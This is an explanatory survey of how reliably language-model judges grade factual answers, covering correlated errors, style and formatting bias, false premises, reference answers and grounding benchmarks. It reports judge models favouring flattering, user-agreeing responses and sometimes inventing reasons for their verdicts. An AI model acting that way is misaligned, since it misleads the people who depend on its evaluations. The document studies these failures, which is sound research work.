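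Judges' errors overlap heavily in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges with quite different designs. Three were language models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text. All five applied the same written criteria to the same human-rated material, such as essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

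The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 errors per model. They checked how the three language models had judged the same cases, which gave 252 verdicts for each decision model. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 (86.5%).

Some repetition would occur anyway, because strict judges will often give the same low grade. To estimate how much, the researchers calculated how often each language model gave that wrong grade in other cases with the same criterion and human label. These rates predicted that the models would repeat 50.3% of Jev's errors and 47.9% of the Decider's. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, which was close to the original result, and 79.8% of the Decider's.

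Judges may be most likely to share confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess over the predicted rate was smaller, at 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and about 9 on the other. Still, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single judge.

These figures can't be read as rates of shared factual error, because many of the criteria concern qualities such as grammar or how interesting a reply is, and human ratings of those can be matters of opinion. On the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters had learned. HealthBench, which tests chatbot replies to health questions against yes-or-no criteria, is closer to factual judging. There the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, a smaller overlap than in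 the earlier figures but still well above the 24.8% expected if errors were independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch cite two earlier studies that found similar patterns across many more models. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among more than 350 models, the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In the same year, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Similar training text and training on other models' output are both plausible causes. The Decider's developers, for instance, used labels from a close relative of one of the language models in the comparison.

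High agreement can also come from shared ignorance. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families each gave more than 9 points to a pitch deck for a Chinese school-tutoring company. All of them missed that a 2021 policy had made the business illegal. When Song and colleagues made judges write down relevant knowledge and possible biases before building their grading criteria, agreement between the judges fell by 21% to 34%. This suggests that much of the earlier agreement came from shared habits, such as rewarding good formatting, though it doesn't prove that the new verdicts were better.

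Judges that see one another's opinions are even less independent. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answer once alone and once after being shown the six-speaker discussion. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's ratings moved towards the position the speakers endorsed. Gemma's and Llama's moved away from it, GPT-4o's and GPT-5.4-mini's moved away to a smaller extent, and Qwen's hardly changed. A panel whose members read each other's verdicts before voting may therefore spread a misconception or overcorrect for it, depending on which models are on the panel.

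### Which misconceptions stronger models still accept

The strongest argument against worrying about misconceptions is that models have become much better at recognising them. TruthfulQA originally found that larger models were generally less truthful, but according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the highest-scoring models by early 2025 were often the most capable ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models have improved too. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, four generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average truth score of 0.80 on TruthfulQA when they answered again without seeing a discussion. That score comes from a classifier, so it isn't directly comparable with the 58% that human graders gave the much larger GPT-3, but the improvement is clear.

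The original argument about imitation applies to models trained only to continue text, which should repeat what is common in that text. Developers now also train models on human feedback and other signals, so a model that has read a myth a thousand times and its correction fifty times can still learn to give the correction when asked for facts. Lin and colleagues expected this kind of training to improve truthfulness more than larger models would. A current frontier model used as a judge would very probably reject the claim about gum.

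Success on TruthfulQA is limited evidence about other misconceptions, though. Every correct answer has a source, often one as accessible as a Wikipedia page, so the benchmark covers false beliefs whose corrections are easy to find. Those are the corrections a large model is most likely to have learned. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, still chose wrongly on about a quarter of TruthfulQA questions when Kapikiran and colleagues asked it to pick the best of four answers.

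Direct evidence about today's strongest models is thin, but the mechanism suggests that the misconceptions they still accept are probably common in ordinary text, with corrections that are rare, recent or confined to specialist sources. In the tutoring company example, text about how to present a start-up is plentiful, but the rule that made the business illegal comes from one country's education policy. Other likely candidates are professional rules of thumb that a regulation has overturned, and scientific findings that textbooks still repeat after later work has failed to confirm them.

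*No Free Labels* found that judges did much better on questions they could answer themselves. Stronger models can answer more questions, which is a reason to expect them to be better judges as well. But people also give stronger judges harder questions, often ones that the generator, which may be just as strong, gets wrong. A judge's average accuracy over all questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on these harder ones.

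If errors become more alike as models improve, a second judge will also catch a smaller share of the false answers the first one accepts. Suppose two weaker judges each accept 20 of 100 false answers, with 8 in common, and two stronger judges each accept 10, with 7 in common. Adding the second weak judge removes 12 of the first one's 20 errors, while adding the second strong judge removes only 3 of 10. The stronger pair still accepts fewer false answers overall, 7 instead of 8. Another judge with similar training is unlikely to catch many of those 7, so someone has to look up the facts.

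## How wording, confidence and false premises sway a judge

A judge can misjudge an answer even when it can recall the relevant fact, because its score may also depend on how the answer is written. This is hard to detect in ordinary test data, where accurate answers are often also longer or better organised, so a judge that favours length can appear to favour accuracy. To separate the effects of writing and accuracy, researchers vary one and keep the other fixed.

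### Two controlled comparisons

In the first comparison, only the wording changes, so a judge of factual correctness should give both versions the same score. In the second, the score should drop because a small change to the wording makes the claim false. The gum example can be used for both comparisons, because "It stays in your body for a few days" is true, and replacing "days" with "years" turns it into the misconception. The scores are again invented.

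| Claim | Plain: "It stays in your body for a few …" | Technical: "Ingested gum persists in the gastrointestinal tract for a few …" |
|---|---|---|
| "days" (true) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| "years" (false) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Technical wording raises the score by 0.15, the difference across each row, and falsehood lowers it by 0.10, the difference down each column. So although this judge does mark the misconception down, it scores the technical false answer above the plain true one. The judge's AUC would be 1 if every answer had the same style, but over all four answers it is 0.75.

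A good judge has to pass both tests. A judge that scored every answer 0.5 would pass the first perfectly, because wording would never change its score, but it would fail the second completely.

### The same claim in other words

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the first comparison to five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means flattering or agreeing with the user. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to reduce that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

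The study used 100 questions for each feature. Three people compared each pair of responses, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The judges were four reward models and three prompted language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). All three language models have since had successors.

The models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier response 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. The prompted judges preferred the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

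Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judges with human preferences, so their results apply differently to factuality. They count list formatting as the mildest problem, with about 15% disagreement, because people liked the lists too. But a judge of factual correctness should give a list and a paragraph the same score if they make the same claims. By that standard, an 89.5% preference for lists is a large effect of wording, even if people share it. These judges were choosing the better response, though, and a prompt that asked only about accuracy might produce smaller effects.

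The rewrites also changed some of the claims. In the published example for length, the short response says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, and the long one adds that 30 minutes a day is recommended and that exercise reduces cortisol. The vague example drops specific claims about visceral fat and diabetes. A judge that preferred either rewrite could have been responding partly to the changed claims.

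Part of the cause is the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two responses had a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models amplified these preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

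The researchers then added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for sycophancy, which the models had not favored too strongly before, so this training can create the opposite bias.

### Where wording explains little

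Tests on mathematical proofs suggest that some newer judges are less sensitive to presentation. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts and seven judge models graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas, on the theory that a page full of symbols looks rigorous. The correlation between this density and the judge's score was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, so density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either judge's scores. For GPT-5.2 Pro the correlation was −0.036, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

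Unlike the controlled comparisons, these correlations in ordinary data may reflect real differences in quality, since a denser proof may be a better one. The same study found little sign that judges favour the style of their own model family. After controlling for the experts' grades and each judge's general strictness, the largest such advantage was 0.033 on the scale from 0 to 1, for Gemini.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers that high-school students had written in real mathematics exams. They rewrote 72 that Gemini 3 Pro had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. In 64 of the 72, the grade was still wrong by at least two points, so untidy presentation was not the main reason for these errors. Some of the eight improvements may be chance, since regrading answers selected because they were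 misgraded will usually produce a few more accurate grades.

These results may differ from those of Bharadwaj and colleagues as much because of the task as because of the models. A grader with a marking scheme can check answers against it, whereas a judge choosing the better of two chat responses has more room to go by style. People can also game graders with incorrect answers written to score highly, and average effects in ordinary data don't measure how well a judge would resist such answers.

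### Confidence and hedging

Confidence is harder to test this way, because a hedge can change the claim. In the original gum example, the hedged true answer scored 0.15 less than the plain one, but it also mentioned a possible blockage, so the difference can't be attributed to the hedge alone. A better test would compare the plain true answer with and without "I think" in front of it.

Guerra and colleagues' rubric doesn't penalize a correct answer for caution, so any drop in its score after adding "I think" would be an error. The rubric is less clear about a hedged misconception such as "I think it stays in your body for years", which doesn't quite state the belief as fact.

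A small penalty for hedging can make a judge score a misconception above a true answer. Suppose a judge gives the true answer 0.80 and the misconception 0.70 when both are stated plainly, but deducts 0.15 from any answer that begins with "I think". A generator that marks its uncertainty by adding "I think" to the true answer then gets 0.65 and loses to one that states the misconception confidently.

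The vagueness results are related to those on hedging but measure a different property. A vague answer makes broad claims that are hard to prove wrong, while a hedged answer can make a precise claim and admit doubt about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may escape penalties in training data because they are harder to falsify, which would lead a judge to both reward vagueness and punish hedging.

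The Korean benchmark KUDGE, which Son and colleagues built in 2024, provides some indirect evidence of how judges respond to hedging. They found 105 answers that people considered incomplete because the generator had refused to answer or had made baseless claims with low confidence. The gap between judges' scores and human scores followed a significantly different pattern on these answers than on the whole set. But the answers combined hedging with a lack of content, so the result doesn't show the effect of hedging alone.

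### One altered fact

Son and colleagues also used the second comparison, with errors inserted by hand. They began with 106 answers that people had scored above 4 out of 5 and removed 18 for which a factual error made no sense, such as invented stories. An annotator then changed a word, sentence or paragraph in each remaining answer to make it false. The researchers kept the 54 answers in which three reviewers all recognised the error.

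Each judge then saw the original next to the altered version and chose the better one. The last column gives the judges' accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary pairs, in which people had rated one answer clearly higher than the other.

| System | Type | Original preferred to altered version | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | language-model judge | 68.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | language-model judge | 66.7% | 87.8% |
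| OffsetBias-RM-8B | reward model | 42.6% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | reward model | 38.9% | 90.2% |

The reward models were as good as the language-model judges on ordinary pairs, but no better than guessing when the two answers differed only in a fact. This shows that a reward model can be about 90% accurate on general quality and still almost never detect a changed fact. It doesn't show that reward models prefer false answers, because with 54 pairs the results are compatible with a true accuracy of 50%.

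Model size may be part of the explanation, along with the type of judge. Both reward models had only 8 billion parameters, and smaller models store fewer facts, including facts about Korea. All four systems are also from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer judges.

Son and colleagues also could not say how many points an altered answer should lose, so when judges graded one answer at a time, the researchers examined the written feedback instead of the score. A more recent paper, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. The researchers started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, chose a target grade from 0 to 7, and inserted errors that lose the right number of points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 flawed solutions, each with a known reason for its grade.

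Two experts graded the solutions. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

This is good evidence that inserted errors remain hard for judges to detect in 2026, at least in difficult mathematics. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions, because a flawed step in an olympiad proof isn't a widely held belief, and a judge might find a false statement about gum much easier to spot. Nobody appears to have repeated the KUDGE experiment on everyday facts with current frontier judges.

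### False premises

A question can also introduce an error. A user who asks "Why does swallowed gum stay in my body for years?" already assumes the misconception. An answer that explains that gum base resists digestion, without correcting the claim about years, may look helpful and contain only true sentences, but it leaves the user with a false belief. A judge that checks each sentence separately, or checks only whether the answer responds to the question, will give it a high score.

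The sycophancy results are relevant here because the questions in that test expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A judge that prefers agreement in 75% to 85% of pairs is poorly suited to rewarding answers that correct the user. However, the test varied how much a response flattered and agreed, and most of the opinions were not matters of fact.

In mathematics, the premise is often an assumption that the proof needs but doesn't state. One problem in QEDBENCH concerned the dual of a plane graph, which has a point for each region of the original drawing. The result requires the graph to be connected, and an expert gave 0.5 to proofs that left this out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave such a proof 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing assumption. Language models also write many flawed proofs that could mislead a judge in this way.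 Gonzalez and colleagues cite BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models wrote rigorous-looking proofs of false theorems.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, counting a score of 0.9 or more as a pass. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that matched the experts best across subjects, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was even closer to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed.

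The judges may have wrongly rejected some proofs for being too brief. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because the experts accepted proofs that left standard steps unstated, while the judges penalized the omissions. In combinatorics, several judges were far too lenient, apparently because the proofs looked rigorous.

### Missing an error and forgiving it

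Suppose two critics both give 4 out of 5 to an answer that repeats the misconception about swallowed gum. One writes that the answer is accurate. This critic missed the error and needs better information. The other writes that gum passes through within days, but that the answer is clear and addresses the question. This critic found the error and needs a different rule for turning errors into scores.

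In the KUDGE feedback, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each named the inserted error in only 9 of 54 altered answers when they graded the answers one at a time. Of the 34 errors that consisted of a changed word, GPT-4o named one and Claude none. When they saw the original answer alongside the altered one, GPT-4o named 26 of the 54 errors and Claude 32. The judges could recognise many of the errors once a comparison drew attention to the right place, so lack of knowledge can't explain all the misses.

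The judges sometimes chose correctly without finding the error. GPT-4o preferred the original in 36 pairs but named the real error in only 26, so in at least 10 pairs it was right for another reason or by luck. It invented a reason in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16.

RealMath-Eval has clearer cases of judges giving high scores despite errors they had identified. Its judges saw a reference solution and a marking scheme, wrote an analysis and then gave a score. In one answer, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but still gave 11 points out of 14, because it credited the later steps as sound reasoning from a wrong start. The experts gave 2. In another answer, a student declared a sequence geometric after checking only the first three terms, and then added up a series incorrectly. Gemini identified both mistakes and gave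 10 points, while the experts gave 5.

Teachers commonly credit later work after an early slip, so Gemini's approach was reasonable, but this marking scheme didn't allow it. Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. They attributed 26 to disagreement about how severe an error was, 20 to gaps in logic and 18 to missing steps or unusual presentation. The categories overlap, since they filed the sequence answer under logic even though Gemini had identified the gap.

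Ambiguity in the marking scheme can't account for most of the disagreement between the judges and the experts. Two people who graded the same 50 answers gave identical scores 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, but none of the four judges matched the experts exactly more than 38% of the time. Gemini did much better on solutions that language models had written to imitate students, matching the experts on 67.6%, so tests that use only model-written errors may overstate judges' accuracy.

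The examples of forgiveness in QEDBENCH need more caution. GPT-5.2 Pro gave one construction 0.5 even though it explained why the construction failed the problem's main requirement. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several responses that contained only the problem and an error message, which people had scored 0. But in the main experiment the judges had to give a score before justifying it, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have noticed some of these flaws only when it could no longer change the score. Gonzalez and colleagues report the same pattern in runs that allowed analysis before or after the decision, but they don't say how often it occurred in each.

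The obvious way to help a judge that misses errors is to give it something to compare the answer with. Telling the judge to look harder did not help in RealMath-Eval, where adding an explicit verification step raised the share of Gemini's grades that were off by two points or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. This would make sense if many of the bad grades came from errors that Gemini had already found.

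To stop a judge from forgiving errors, the scoring rule has to change, and a stricter instruction may not be enough. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that also penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, its false acceptance rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.4%. They conclude that judges largely ignore such instructions. The test is not quite fair, though, because the experts had graded under the more permissive rubric, so a judge that faithfully followed the stricter one would have agreed less with their scores.

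Ospanov and colleagues changed the scoring procedure instead. Their method makes the model write a defence of every grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each grade is. After one rating per grade, it spends the remaining attempts on whichever grade has the highest value of

average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the model has already rated that grade, and c sets how much to favour grades with few ratings. The method returns mostly to grades that look fair while occasionally rechecking the others. It reduced grading error by 14% compared with an earlier grader, ProofGrader. The same model writes and rates the defences, however, so an error that it can't recognise will survive every round.

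Factual answers allow a simpler rule, in which the critic lists any false claims and a program rejects the answer if the critic lists even one, however well written the rest is. This would stop a critic from accepting an answer despite a misconception it had recognised. It would also reject true answers whenever the critic invented an error, as the two judges in the KUDGE comparison did in about a quarter of the pairs.

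## Giving the judge a reference answer, a source or a search tool

A critic can list only the false claims it recognises, so a judge that has learned a misconception needs evidence from outside its own training. If that evidence is a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two texts. If it is a document that the answer being judged has to follow, the judge has to find the passage that settles each claim. A judge with a search tool must also find the document and decide whether to trust it.

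### The same answers judged with and without evidence

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) shows how much the kind of evidence given to a judge matters. The study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, with correct answers computed from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded every answer under three conditions: with the correct answer and its permitted margin of error, with the material the answering system had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer being graded.

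| Judge | Evidence | False answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | none | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | none | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| | retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
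| | none | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made almost no mistakes when it had the reference answer. These rates imply that without the reference, only about 62% of the answers it accepted were true. Retrieved material raised that to just 66%. The judge saw at most eight passages per question, too few to determine a median that depends on hundreds of papers.

The most accurate of the six systems could query the database of device records as well as retrieve text, and 52.6% of its answers were correct. Its errors were the hardest to detect. Without evidence, Opus accepted 46.6% of this system's false answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved only text. When Opus was given the queries and their results, it detected mistakes such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the false answers. With the reference answer, it accepted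 0.8%.

Without evidence, the two smaller judges ranked the six systems almost at random. Both gave first place to a system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. The results show that a strong judge in 2026 can still depend heavily on a reference answer. They don't measure how often judges accept popular misconceptions, because the questions ask for specialist statistics.

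Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in three languages. Adding the reference answer to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human judgments on a subset. They advise evaluators to grade a sample with reference answers before relying on a judge without them. Evaluators can use this sample to estimate the judge's false acceptance rate on their task.

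### References that contradict the judge's beliefs

A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Each question had two references, the original and the swapped one, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference. The judges had to grade by the reference they were given, so when it was wrong, the candidate that matched it should have passed and the true answer should have failed.

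In a random swap, the new reference was an answer of the same type from another question (for example, one person's name replaced another's). In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but believable answer as the new reference. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Original reference | Plausible swap |
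|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and one that ignored the swapped reference and judged by the truth would score 0%. Most of the errors were rejections of candidates that matched the wrong reference, but Llama's 36.2% is too low for these alone to explain it. Even if Llama rejected every such candidate, it must also have accepted at least 27.6% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

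The drop was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller on questions whose answers change quickly. Both patterns suggest that judges override a reference when their training strongly favors a different answer.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. A more direct instruction reduced its drop on SciQ under random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop slightly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is fundamental and persists in larger models. However, their GPT-5 results are evidence against this, since its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The problem looks serious for older and smaller judges but minor for at least one stronger model.

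Misconceptions raise the reverse conflict, in which the reference is right and the judge is wrong. Another part of the experiment came close to testing this. It used questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference, and made the judge's own answer the swapped reference. The judge graded with nearly the same accuracy whether the reference contradicted its answer or matched it. Similarly, *No Free Labels* found that judges graded well with a human-written reference on questions they had answered incorrectly. But a wrong answer to a trivia question may be only a guess, and a reference might override a guess more easily than a misconception that appeared thousands of times in the judge's training data.

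### References that omit correct answers

Reference lists are often incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how this affects a judge, using 624 short answers that people had also labelled. A judge that saw only the references accepted 5 false answers and rejected 66 true ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. An answer that matches a reference is therefore very likely to be true, but one that doesn't match may be true as well.

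How strictly to grade a partial match is a policy choice. The human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) had instructions to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20". In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, human raters were more willing to accept an answer that was consistent with the official one but less specific. The judge was stricter than these raters, rejecting 15% of the answers they called correct and accepting only 3% of those they called incorrect. If the raters had followed the rule from *Judging the Judges*, the same judge would probably have agreed with them more often.

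Marking correct answers as false can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong calibration method. Feng and colleagues compared the raw confidence that models stated in their answers with recalibrated confidence. For one correct answer, the raw confidence was 1.00 and the recalibrated confidence was 0.72. The raw confidence should have scored better on the Brier score, with a penalty of 0 against 0.08. But exact matching labelled the answer false because its wording differed from the reference. The penalties then became 1 and 0.52, so the recalibrated confidence scored better.

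Across 141 answers, exact matching missed 42% of the correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones, so all its errors favoured whichever method had less confidence in a correct answer. The chosen methods beat raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when exact matching supplied the labels, but were worse by 0.103 when humans did. With a threshold of 0.8, they would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 while rejecting only 7.8 more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the test on new questions, the chosen methods were worse by only 0.017 under human labels, with an interval that included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

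Their remedy, FactForm, accepts a match with the reference and otherwise looks for evidence:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and summarises what they return in a short note. If the results don't settle the question, there is no note.
2. The judge fills in a fixed form. It records whether the answer commits to a claim, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a material error.
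3. A program converts the form into a score. A match with a reference gets full marks before any deduction for material errors. If there is no match, the note decides.
4. If the answer differs from the references and the note is silent, the judge uses its own knowledge, and an answer it believes correct gets a form score of 0.75.

On 998 new answers, 400 of them checked by people, FactForm had an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.930 for the best of eight other graders. True answers lost an average of 0.08 points, compared with 0.20 under an ordinary yes-or-no judge. False answers gained an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.03 under that judge. The method therefore mostly corrects excessive strictness, but it is also slightly more lenient toward false answers. The last step can also accept a misconception, because the score of 0.75 depends only on the judge's own assessment.

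### Checking an answer against a document

A judge that can't see a document has very little evidence for deciding whether the document supports an answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge checked this reply three times without the passages and found no error. When given the passages, the judge pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

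They then tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims labeled by whether a source supports them. The judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the best judge without the source did far worse than the worst judge with it.

All three researchers work for a company, Hosho, so readers may want independent confirmation. They recorded their predictions in advance, but in a private repository, and they report that only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. The direction of the main result is hardly in doubt, because the labels define errors relative to a source that the judge can't see in the weaker condition. The result tells us less about truth, because a judge without the source might correctly reject a false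 claim that the source supports, and this test would count that as a mistake.

More material doesn't always help the judge. In the same experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Giving the judge a plausible document of the same length but on the wrong subject raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

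A reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of the errors it flagged that were real), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and a judge that compares them may mistake a difference for an error. A reference is therefore a good substitute for the source only when few different answers would be correct.

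### FACTS Grounding and its judges

A benchmark that checks answers against documents has to prevent models from scoring well by making hardly any claims. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how Google's FACTS Grounding does it. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the document can satisfy, and writes a long response. The second version of the benchmark scores the response as follows:

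1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether the document or the request supports every claim in the response that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
2. The benchmark calculates the share of responses that each judge passes and averages the two shares. The judges don't have to agree on a response.
3. The same two models decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it.

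A summary can evade the user's request even when the source document supports every word. For example, a user might give the model a report on wind energy and ask for the main advantages and disadvantages, and the summary might say only that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges.

Google used two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because models tend to favour their own answers. Averaging their scores halves the effect of one judge's favouritism but doesn't remove it. Both judges also appear in the ranking, where GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro with 74.2%.

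To choose the judges, the researchers compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The published rates imply these counts for the two they chose:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported responses accepted (of 252) | 210 (83%) | 183 (73%) |
| Unsupported responses accepted (of 68) | 35 (51%) | 22 (32%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the responses that people had rated as unsupported. Both judges were also less accurate overall (75.9% and 71.6%) than a rule that accepts every response, which would have been right 78.8% of the time. But raw accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a judge, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, yet accepted 58 of the 68 unsupported responses. The researchers chose by macro-F1, which weights performance on supported and unsupported responses equally.

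The judges' errors partly cancel out in the published score. On these 320 responses, the two judges' pass rates would have averaged 70.3%, while people passed 78.8%. This 8.5-point gap is larger than most differences between neighbouring models in the ranking. The models' order may still hold, but only if the judges make similar errors on every model's responses.

The prompt strongly affected how strictly GPT-5 judged. With the first version's prompt, it accepted 234 of the supported responses and 49 of the unsupported ones. With the slightly modified prompt, it accepted 183 and 22. The new wording in effect moved the threshold for acceptance, so scores from the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable.

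Google validated its other FACTS graders in different ways. For questions about images, people wrote a list of relevant facts for each question, and the judge checks responses against the list. The judge correctly identified 78% of responses that contained a contradiction. For short questions answered from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times against a known answer, and may reply that it is unsure. Google compared this grader with a panel that included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and found the same ranking of models. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because the three judges may share errors.

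### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single verdict on all of them doesn't show which are false. Most current methods therefore check the claims one at a time. The approach comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues added in 2024. SAFE works in four steps:

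1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "It stays there for a few days" becomes "Swallowed gum stays in the body for a few days".
2. For each claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another, up to five times.
3. The model decides whether the results support the claim.
4. A program combines the verdicts into one score.

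If S claims have support and N don't, the simplest score is precision:

precision = S / (S + N)

FActScore averages this over a model's answers. A model can achieve perfect precision by stating one safe fact, so Wei and colleagues also measured recall against K, the number of supported claims that a reader would want:

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

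F1@K is zero if none of an answer's claims are supported. A short answer to the gum question might make two true claims, while a long one might make nine true claims about how gum is made and digested and then add the false claim that gum stays in the body for years.

| Answer | Supported | Not supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
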